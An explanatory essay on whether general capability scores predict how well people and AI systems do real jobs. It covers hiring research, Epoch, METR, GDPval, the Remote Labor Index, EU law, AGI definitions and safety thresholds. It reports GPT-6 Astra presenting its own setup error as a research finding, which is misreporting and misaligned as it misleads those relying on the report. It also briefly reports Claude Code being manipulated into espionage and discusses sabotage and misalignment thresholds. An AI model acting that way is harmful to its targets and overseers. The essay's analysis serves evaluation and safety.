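Psychologists have often compared people's general mental ability with their job performance. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter combined decades of research and estimated the correlation at 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31.

Much of the difference comes from a statistical correction. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, who may all have scored fairly well on the test. If their scores are similar, the scores can't explain much of the difference in their work, and the correlation comes out too low. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate includes an upward correction for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that the correction was too large because, in most of the studies, workers' scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores do.

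The table shows what each correlation would mean for an employer if test scores and job performance both followed a bell curve.

| | Correlation of 0.51 | Correlation of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in performance that test scores account for | 26% | 10% |
| Chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants is better at the job | 67% | 60% |
| Chance that an applicant one standard deviation above average on the test is below average at the job | 28% | 37% |

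A company that hires hundreds of people can benefit from even the lower correlation, because a small advantage adds up. But it can conclude little about one applicant. The average correlation also may not apply to the job it wants to fill, since Schmidt and Hunter's figures ranged from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work. And a correlation describes which applicants are likely to do better than others, but not how many of them will do the job well enough.

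In Sackett and colleagues' analysis, measures closer to the job predicted performance somewhat better than general ability did. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, and tests of job knowledge had a correlation of 0.40. Samples of the work itself had a correlation of 0.33, barely higher than that of general ability.

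### Two models with the same general score

There is much less evidence about AI. Dhar and colleagues, who want to measure generality without intelligence, compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score was not necessarily rated higher on LMArena. This counts against ARC-AGI as a predictor of which answers people prefer, but people can prefer an answer that would be no use at work.

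In October 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its employees.

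*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's tasks, each meeting 65% of the requirements, although Astra led on the general index by 169 to 166. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions of the two models were roughly tied on the index, but that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Fable scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees on any task.

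Both results are less decisive than they sound. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, 17 points equals about two tasks, and a model might do better or worse on another attempt. The uniform failure depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

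The mistakes are harder to explain away. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small text allowance that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report with that error could satisfy most of Epoch's requirements and still mislead anyone who relied on it. Hong and colleagues consider a 65% score a failed task because a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

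Epoch's results suggest that general scores can reveal large differences. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading commercial models did best. They also trail those models by six to seven months on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index.

General measures are much less useful to a buyer choosing between the two or three leading models, because those models all score highly. Test scores explain less about job performance among people an employer has already hired for the same reason. Similarly, height is an advantage in basketball but a poor guide to which professional player is best, because nearly all of them are tall.

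Models rank differently on different sets of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar weakness. It led Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's overall index but trailed by three on a version limited to software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A company choosing a model for programming would have learned more from the narrower index.

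Even new tasks of the same general kind can change which model scores higher. On the public tasks of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 by 86.0% to 78.6%. On an extended version from Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations, Fable 5 led by 65.3% to 61.8%.

A general percentage is also a bad guide to how much of a job a system can do. GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of human-like abilities. A few months after GPT-5's release, the Remote Labor Index began testing AI agents on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compared each result with a paid professional's work. The best agent then produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored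 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The 57% and the 2.5% have no common unit, so they don't contradict each other. A system might have most of the abilities a project needs and still fail because it lacks one of them.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR, which measures AI models' time horizons, also ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They carried out 246 real tasks on those projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

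Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. AI instead increased that time by 19%, but after finishing, the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Domenic, one of the participants, reported a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40%.

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, measured largely on programming tasks. This did not establish that the model would save programmers time, because a time horizon describes what an AI can do alone, on tasks that are new to the people METR times. The trial measured whether AI helped experts who already knew the code well. The model could be good at working alone on unfamiliar tasks and still not help these experts, even though both jobs consist of programming.

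These tools are now far out of date, and METR has not been able to measure the effect of newer ones reliably. It began a larger experiment in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) expects this to make the estimated benefit too low, presumably because the developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up. Bowley (2026) warns in *METR’s developer productivity research* against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

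A reanalysis of the later data suggests that the benefit depends on the task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall. The gain was 12% on tasks the developers had expected to finish much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. All three estimates come from data METR considers unreliable. If the pattern is real, the developers' knowledge of a particular task helped predict where AI would be useful, even though their estimates in the earlier trial were badly wrong on average.

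METR also compared two ways of judging code that an AI wrote by itself in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from projects in the original trial. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found none of it ready to add to the project. The code often worked but was poorly written or lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that the passing code would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task.

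An automatic test can check whether a program gives the right output, but the people who maintain a project also need to understand and change the code later. METR's comparison shows that a pass rate can seriously overestimate how often the work is ready to use. Because METR made this comparison with only one model, we can't tell from it whether models that pass more tests also write more usable code.

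### Predicting success from a task's demands

A single score might predict badly because it leaves out what a task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose describing tasks and systems on the same set of scales:

1. They wrote 18 scales for the demands that a question can make. Most concern abilities, such as logical reasoning, or knowledge of a field. Two others cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more.
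2. An AI model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.
3. Fifteen language models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, based on questions where no other demand is higher.
4. For each model, the researchers trained a small program to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The program used the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess.

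Suppose a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and very little else. A system with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail, however well it scores on physics knowledge. An overall average would not reveal this weakness.

The averages also depend on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly, and its ability score in natural science was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3.

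Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions using AUROC. This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

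The researchers point out that a model's average accuracy would score only 0.5, because it assigns the same chance of success to every question. This is a weak baseline, since even separate averages for easy and hard subjects would do better. For a fairer comparison, they trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours for each model, compared with four seconds for the program that used the ratings. These results are good evidence that knowing a question's demands helps to predict success on unfamiliar questions.

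The predictions were least dependable for models that reason at length before answering, the kind that companies now sell most. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. One likely reason is that the collection had too few very hard questions, so the best models still often succeeded at level 5. The researchers expect a wider range of questions to improve the predictions, but they have not yet shown this.

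Moving from exam questions to a job could reduce the accuracy further. The questions contained only text, and few required a model to act, observe the result and change its plan. The tasks within one job may make similar demands, which would make the ratings less useful for telling which tasks a system can do. Scoring answers only for correctness also leaves out the collateral effects that IEEE's committee included in effectiveness, such as a breach of a client's privacy.

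The system's profile is general, but the method also requires information about the system's purpose to make a prediction. To predict how well a system would search its emails, a law firm would have to describe the search and have someone rate the demands of typical examples.

### Deciding whether to run a trial

Suppose a law firm can choose from 20 search tools, only four of which are good enough for its work. Ten of the tools have high general scores, and three of the four good ones are in this group. A high scorer picked at random has a 30% chance of being good enough, compared with 10% for a low scorer. The firm should therefore try the high scorers first. But if it bought one at random without a trial, it would have a 70% chance of getting a tool that isn't good enough.

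A general score can therefore justify a trial if the trial costs little and people can catch the system's mistakes before they cause harm. Epoch's chart-making is a good candidate, because a designer can spot a cluttered chart and discard it. A high score is most useful when the job resembles the tasks used to measure it and the alternatives score much lower. If two systems score almost the same, the buyer should try both.

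A low general score is a bad reason to reject a specialised tool. Some document-search systems in the TREC evaluations outperformed human reviewers at finding relevant documents, though they had essentially no general intelligence.

Where mistakes are serious or hard to notice, the buyer needs to test the system on its intended purpose and score the most important cases separately. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall but 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, whose condition was still untreated and could kill them. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would have overestimated how well the software worked for the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A general intelligence score would have been even less useful for judging this.

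The buyer also has to choose realistic test cases. Guha and colleagues report that a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters gave false information in response to 33% of queries in an academic study, while the company's own tests found an error rate of 10%. The company had not published its questions, so outsiders could not tell whether the questions explained the difference. A law firm could get a more useful figure by testing the tool on questions its own lawyers have recently researched.

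During a trial, the buyer should measure results as well as asking staff whether the system helps. The developers in METR's first experiment were experts in their own projects, and they thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

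## How can a system with no single purpose be judged effective?

Before running a trial, a buyer has to decide what the system should do. That was easy for the tools IEEE's committee had in mind in 2019, such as software that searches emails or estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. AI companies now sell their leading models for almost anything people do at a computer. A firm that gives such a model to all its staff may end up using it in hundreds of ways, and nobody can list them all in advance.

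The firm's target purpose has to be specific enough for someone to tell whether the system has achieved it, and "general use" is not. If an assistant writes good letters but invents court cases, nobody can tell whether it succeeds at "general use" without deciding how much each task matters.

A broad purpose can still be specific. Handling the routine paperwork of a 40-person law firm involves dozens of tasks, but the firm can list most of them, count how often each comes up, and decide what would be a failure.

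### How EU law treats general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one definition based on purpose and another based on breadth. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. IEEE's target purpose differs slightly because it depends on what the people deploying the system use it for.

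A *general-purpose AI model*, by contrast, must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The Act does not specify how many tasks are enough or how to test for them.

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on applying this definition. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission did not think it feasible to list precisely the characteristics that make a model general-purpose. Instead, it normally treats a model as general-purpose if the model meets two conditions:

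- Its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The European Commission called the amount of computation an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It had first proposed a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and raised it tenfold after a public consultation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that meets both conditions may still not qualify if it lacks significant generality. For example, a company could use 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model that only transcribes speech, and the model may not qualify because it generates text for only one kind of task. A model below the threshold may qualify if it is significantly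 general.

The first condition measures what a developer put into a model and the second describes the form of the model's output, so neither measures generality directly. They are still a sensible way to sort models quickly. A developer knows roughly how much computation it used, whereas people would argue about which tasks to include in a test of generality. Larger training runs also tend to produce models that do better on many benchmarks at once. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless the Commission lowers it or relies more on the exceptions.

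The exceptions also show that the Commission does not equate generality with computation. To apply them, someone has to judge whether the range of things a model can do is wide enough. EU law therefore uses generality as a criterion but provides no scale for measuring it.

This classification determines the legal duties of a model's provider, but it is not evidence that the model does any job well. When someone uses a general-purpose system for something the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the Act's accuracy requirements will apply in light of that intended purpose. A company that repurposes a system in this way will take on the provider's duties.

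### Testing each use separately

The most direct solution is to treat a general-purpose system as many systems and validate each use. A law firm, for example, would test an AI assistant separately on summarising contracts, writing letters and checking citations. The results would be as informative as those from testing a specialised tool.

However, review time rises quickly with the number of tasks. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time at one task, a reviewer has to check about 300 random cases and find no failures. At five minutes a case, that takes 25 hours. Forty tasks would take 1,000 hours, and the firm might have to repeat much of the work whenever the developer updated the model.

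Staff will also think of uses that nobody tested. The firm could forbid them, but it would lose much of the benefit of a general-purpose system. A reasonable compromise is to validate only the uses in which mistakes would be serious or hard to notice.

### A portfolio with weights and minimum scores

The firm could instead evaluate the system on a stated *portfolio* of purposes. It would weight each purpose by how often the work comes up and how much success is worth, and set a minimum score for each. Here is an invented portfolio for two assistants, D and E:

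| Purpose | Weight | Minimum | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising contracts | 60% | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Drafting letters | 30% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Checking citations | 10% | 95% | 70% | 97% |
| **Weighted average** | | | **88%** | **83%** |

D has the higher average but falls below the minimum for citations, so the firm should choose E or use D only for the other two jobs. Without the minimum, D's high score for letters would offset its low score for citations, and bad citations could get a lawyer punished.

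A portfolio uses the same arithmetic as a general index, but the weights in a general index amount to an unstated purpose. With a portfolio, the firm states its purpose and derives the weights from its own work. This makes the result an effectiveness evaluation, provided the test cases are realistic and the firm also checks for collateral effects, such as breaches of confidentiality.

The weights will go out of date as people find new uses. If citations grew to 40% of the work, contracts fell to 40% and letters to 20%, E would lead by 88% to 82% even without the minimum. The firm could keep its test current by drawing cases at random from a log of staff requests to the system. But a random sample can easily miss rare requests. If one request in 1,000 concerns a client's imminent deadline, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The firm should therefore test rare but serious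 uses separately.

### Economic output as the purpose

A researcher who wants to evaluate a model for society as a whole has no single firm whose needs can supply the weights. One alternative is to use the work that people pay for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a benchmark for OpenAI on this principle:

1. They selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP).
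2. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if an AI model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations.
3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a person. The average task takes an expert seven hours.
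4. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by people and AI models and ranked them.

A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with the professional's. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

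More recent results often come from a version by Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models' work with one another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 on this version. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 12-point gap means the judge would prefer Fable's work about 52% of the time. Because the comparisons include no human work, the ratings do not show how either model compares with a professional.

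GDPval's comparisons are realistic in many ways but have weaknesses. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, and Grok's work occasionally included its name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An expert's preference also does not show that the work is good enough to use, since both reports may be poor.

The choice of occupations and weights matters too. GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so each counts equally, regardless of its total wages. It also leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The prompts supply all the context a model needs, whereas workers often have to find out what a client wants. When the researchers supplied less context, the model they tested did worse.

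### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from work that freelancers had already done. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects, most of them from the website Upwork. They kept 240, which had taken people 29 hours on average. Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the AI's work is at least as good and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

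They also report results in dollars, counting each successful project at the price of the human work. This changes the order of two early models:

| | Projects completed | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |

Grok 4 ranks above GPT-5 if every project counts equally, but below it if projects are weighted by their dollar value. The percentages correspond to only five and four projects, so they are poor evidence about which model was better. But because the ranking depends on the weights, even measuring "economic output" requires choosing them.

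The best success rate had risen from 2.5% to Fable 5's 15.8% by July 2026, partly because of better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. It also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

The center tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models well but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. The model made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D design was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the design file to see this, and the center thinks AI judges are still too weak at operating the software needed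 to do so.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use paid work as the standard, yet their results are far apart:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, documents and spreadsheets | Video, design and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
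| Score of GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The two GPT-5.2 scores come from different settings and software, which may explain some of the gap. The kind of work probably matters more, since models were much better with text than with video and 3D design. Project length alone does not explain the gap, because the models' success rates in the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. In minutes, the models could finish some coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

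A buyer who wants to know whether AI can do "economically valuable work" therefore has to specify which work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are self-contained and the model cannot ask questions. Even near-perfect scores would not show that AI could replace whole jobs. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more time delegating tasks and checking the results, as programmers already do.

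Paid work is also an incomplete measure of what people value. A model may be very effective at helping someone care for a parent at home, but the benefit doesn't show up in anyone's wages.

### Defining AGI by economic value

OpenAI applies a similar standard to AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Paid work is so varied that a system meeting this definition would need a very broad range of abilities.

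The word "most" doesn't specify how to weight different kinds of work. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at all office work and nothing else, and office work makes up 40% of jobs but 60% of wages. The system is AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs. The work people do also changes over time. When electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people moved to jobs that calculators could not do. An AI system might outperform people at most of the work done in 2018 but much less of the work done in 2030.

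For years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made the definition worth billions of dollars. Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a more concrete test than the charter's. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes:

- In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.
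- In a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, the companies defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
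- In February 2026, they said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.
- In April 2026, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

Profit is a poor measure of generality, though it is easier to audit than intelligence. A narrow system that discovered valuable drugs might earn $100 billion, while a much broader system might earn far less if competitors offered equally good ones and drove the price down. The expert panel would have provided independent judges, but they would also have needed a test to apply.

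OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

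Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman linked the new era to Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. He said AGI had come piece by piece, not in the single moment he once expected. Astra's computer use is an advance towards the charter's standard, because so much paid work happens on computers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, and took about half as long per task.

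But the launch did not include a test of the charter's definition. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own measure of economically valuable work. In November, Astra's successor did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of the tasks that Hong reported. Epoch's tasks are too few to show whether AI outperforms people at most work, but the results are a reason not to assume that it does.

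In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's remark as a claim about history. People can say that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone, even though it lacked many features of later ones. That is a fair way to describe a turning point, but it is hard to disprove because nobody has to state in advance what Astra must be able to do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that whoever defines AGI also controls when people can announce its arrival. The paper treats the economic definition as undecided without evidence that AI is replacing human labour. Companies have a financial interest in the answer, which is a good reason to ask for a stated test and independent results.

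The charter and the contract both replaced general ability with a chosen purpose. The charter's was to do paid work better than people, and the contract's was to earn enough to pay early investors. Brockman set no threshold, but his emphasis on computer use gave particular weight to office work.

### Whether a broad enough portfolio is general

A defender of economic measures could accept all this and reply that success at a very broad portfolio of tasks is what people mean by general ability, since people don't expect a generally capable person to be good at everything. Mazeika and colleagues make the related argument that an AI system that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people have, and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared.

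This is a strong reply. As a portfolio grows, a system is less able to do well on it through a few special skills. The weights also matter less as a system improves, because people who disagree about which purposes matter most can still agree that it passes if it meets a demanding minimum for every purpose. Current models are too uneven for that, so the weights still affect which one ranks highest.

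The argument depends heavily on the condition about overfitting, though. A system trained on every kind of project in the portfolio might still fail at a new kind. To check for this, evaluators need to keep adding work that nobody could have prepared for. Even the Remote Labor Index, which is unusually broad, covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes tutoring, managing a team and anything else that requires talking to a client.

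A buyer also cannot tell from a broad portfolio which purposes a system will fail at. Suppose a system is good enough for 95 of 100 purposes, and most people agree to call it general. If a company needs 20 of the 100 purposes, chosen at random, there is only a 32% chance that the system is good enough for all 20. The company would need the separate result for each purpose to find out where it still needs a person or another tool.

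## What are general measures useful for, if not effectiveness?

IEEE's committee thought people might want general measures because they fear that AI systems will one day go beyond their intended purposes and overwhelm their users. A test of fitness for purpose can easily miss this danger because it covers only the intended use. A law firm could run 10,000 document searches with an AI system without a mistake and still not know whether the system could break into a computer network, since none of the searches required that.

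Liu and colleagues describe an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's programming agent, Claude Code, into spying on about 30 targets around the world. The agent carried out 80% to 90% of the attack by itself. Testing how well Claude Code writes programs for customers would not have revealed how much of an espionage campaign it could run.

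In that case people turned the system to another purpose, but the committee also fears systems that exceed their purpose without anyone asking them to. Either way, the possible harm depends partly on what the system can do. A measure of capability helps people estimate how bad the harm could be, but not how likely it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore combines several claims to argue that the risk from Anthropic's own models is low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern misalignment (goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend) and the chance that Anthropic has failed to notice it.

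### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each and state what the company will do when a model reaches it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Several of them set a threshold for AI's ability to do AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that this ability alone could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. The ability to do AI R&D is also easier to assess than the ability to do research in fields such as energy or weapons.

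OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls the same danger AI self-improvement. The table compares these two policies with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Framework | What it measures | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Automation of AI R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Security projects, records of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review of risk reports |
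| OpenAI (April 2025) | AI self-improvement | High: as helpful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated AI research | High: stricter security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Automation of AI R&D | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stricter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
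| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Many capabilities, including autonomous operation and automation of AI R&D | Each company defines its own levels of risk | The company may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable |

Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current on December 2. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its framework remained the foundation of its approach, and published a second document explaining how its practices fit the Code of Practice and California law. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses such a risk. That threshold is 100 times the one the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

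Most of these thresholds do not use a strictly general measure. They apply to a model whatever its customers do with it, but each one concerns a particular danger, and someone had to choose which dangers to include. General scores are more useful earlier, for deciding which models need a closer look. Anthropic promises a new risk analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. OpenAI has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses alongside the company's assessment of self-improvement.

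A single score could not replace separate assessments of self-improvement and cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. But both models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so Sol needs the stronger protection against hackers that this level calls for, even though it rated lower for self-improvement.

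Some thresholds also depend on how people use a model. Anthropic has one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations using them. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Only the last condition describes the model itself, so the same model could meet the threshold at a company that lets it run the servers but not at one that uses it to proofread letters.

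Safety evaluators also treat an inconclusive test as a reason for caution, because they need evidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. A buyer would count the same test against the system, for lack of evidence that it can do the job. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level. An imprecise measure can therefore justify precautions even if it is too imprecise for choosing between two products.

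### Measuring the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to measure a broad capability precisely enough to act on it. In 2024, the company tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Anthropic (2026) had already said in February that ruling out that its models had reached the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

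The policy now includes a test of whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as would otherwise be expected in two. This test does not depend on any particular set of tasks. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold improvement. A year at double speed would bring a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement.

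The company must compare its current pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models in those conditions. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, because a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

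A general index can rank models correctly without showing whether the rate of progress has doubled. Suppose the best model's score on an invented index rises from 100 to 110, then to 120, then to 139 in three successive years. The last gain is 1.9 times each earlier one, so the rate has not quite doubled. Squaring every score keeps the models in the same order but makes the last gain 2.1 times the larger of the earlier two. The answer depends on whether equal gains in score represent equal amounts of progress, which is very hard to establish for intelligence.

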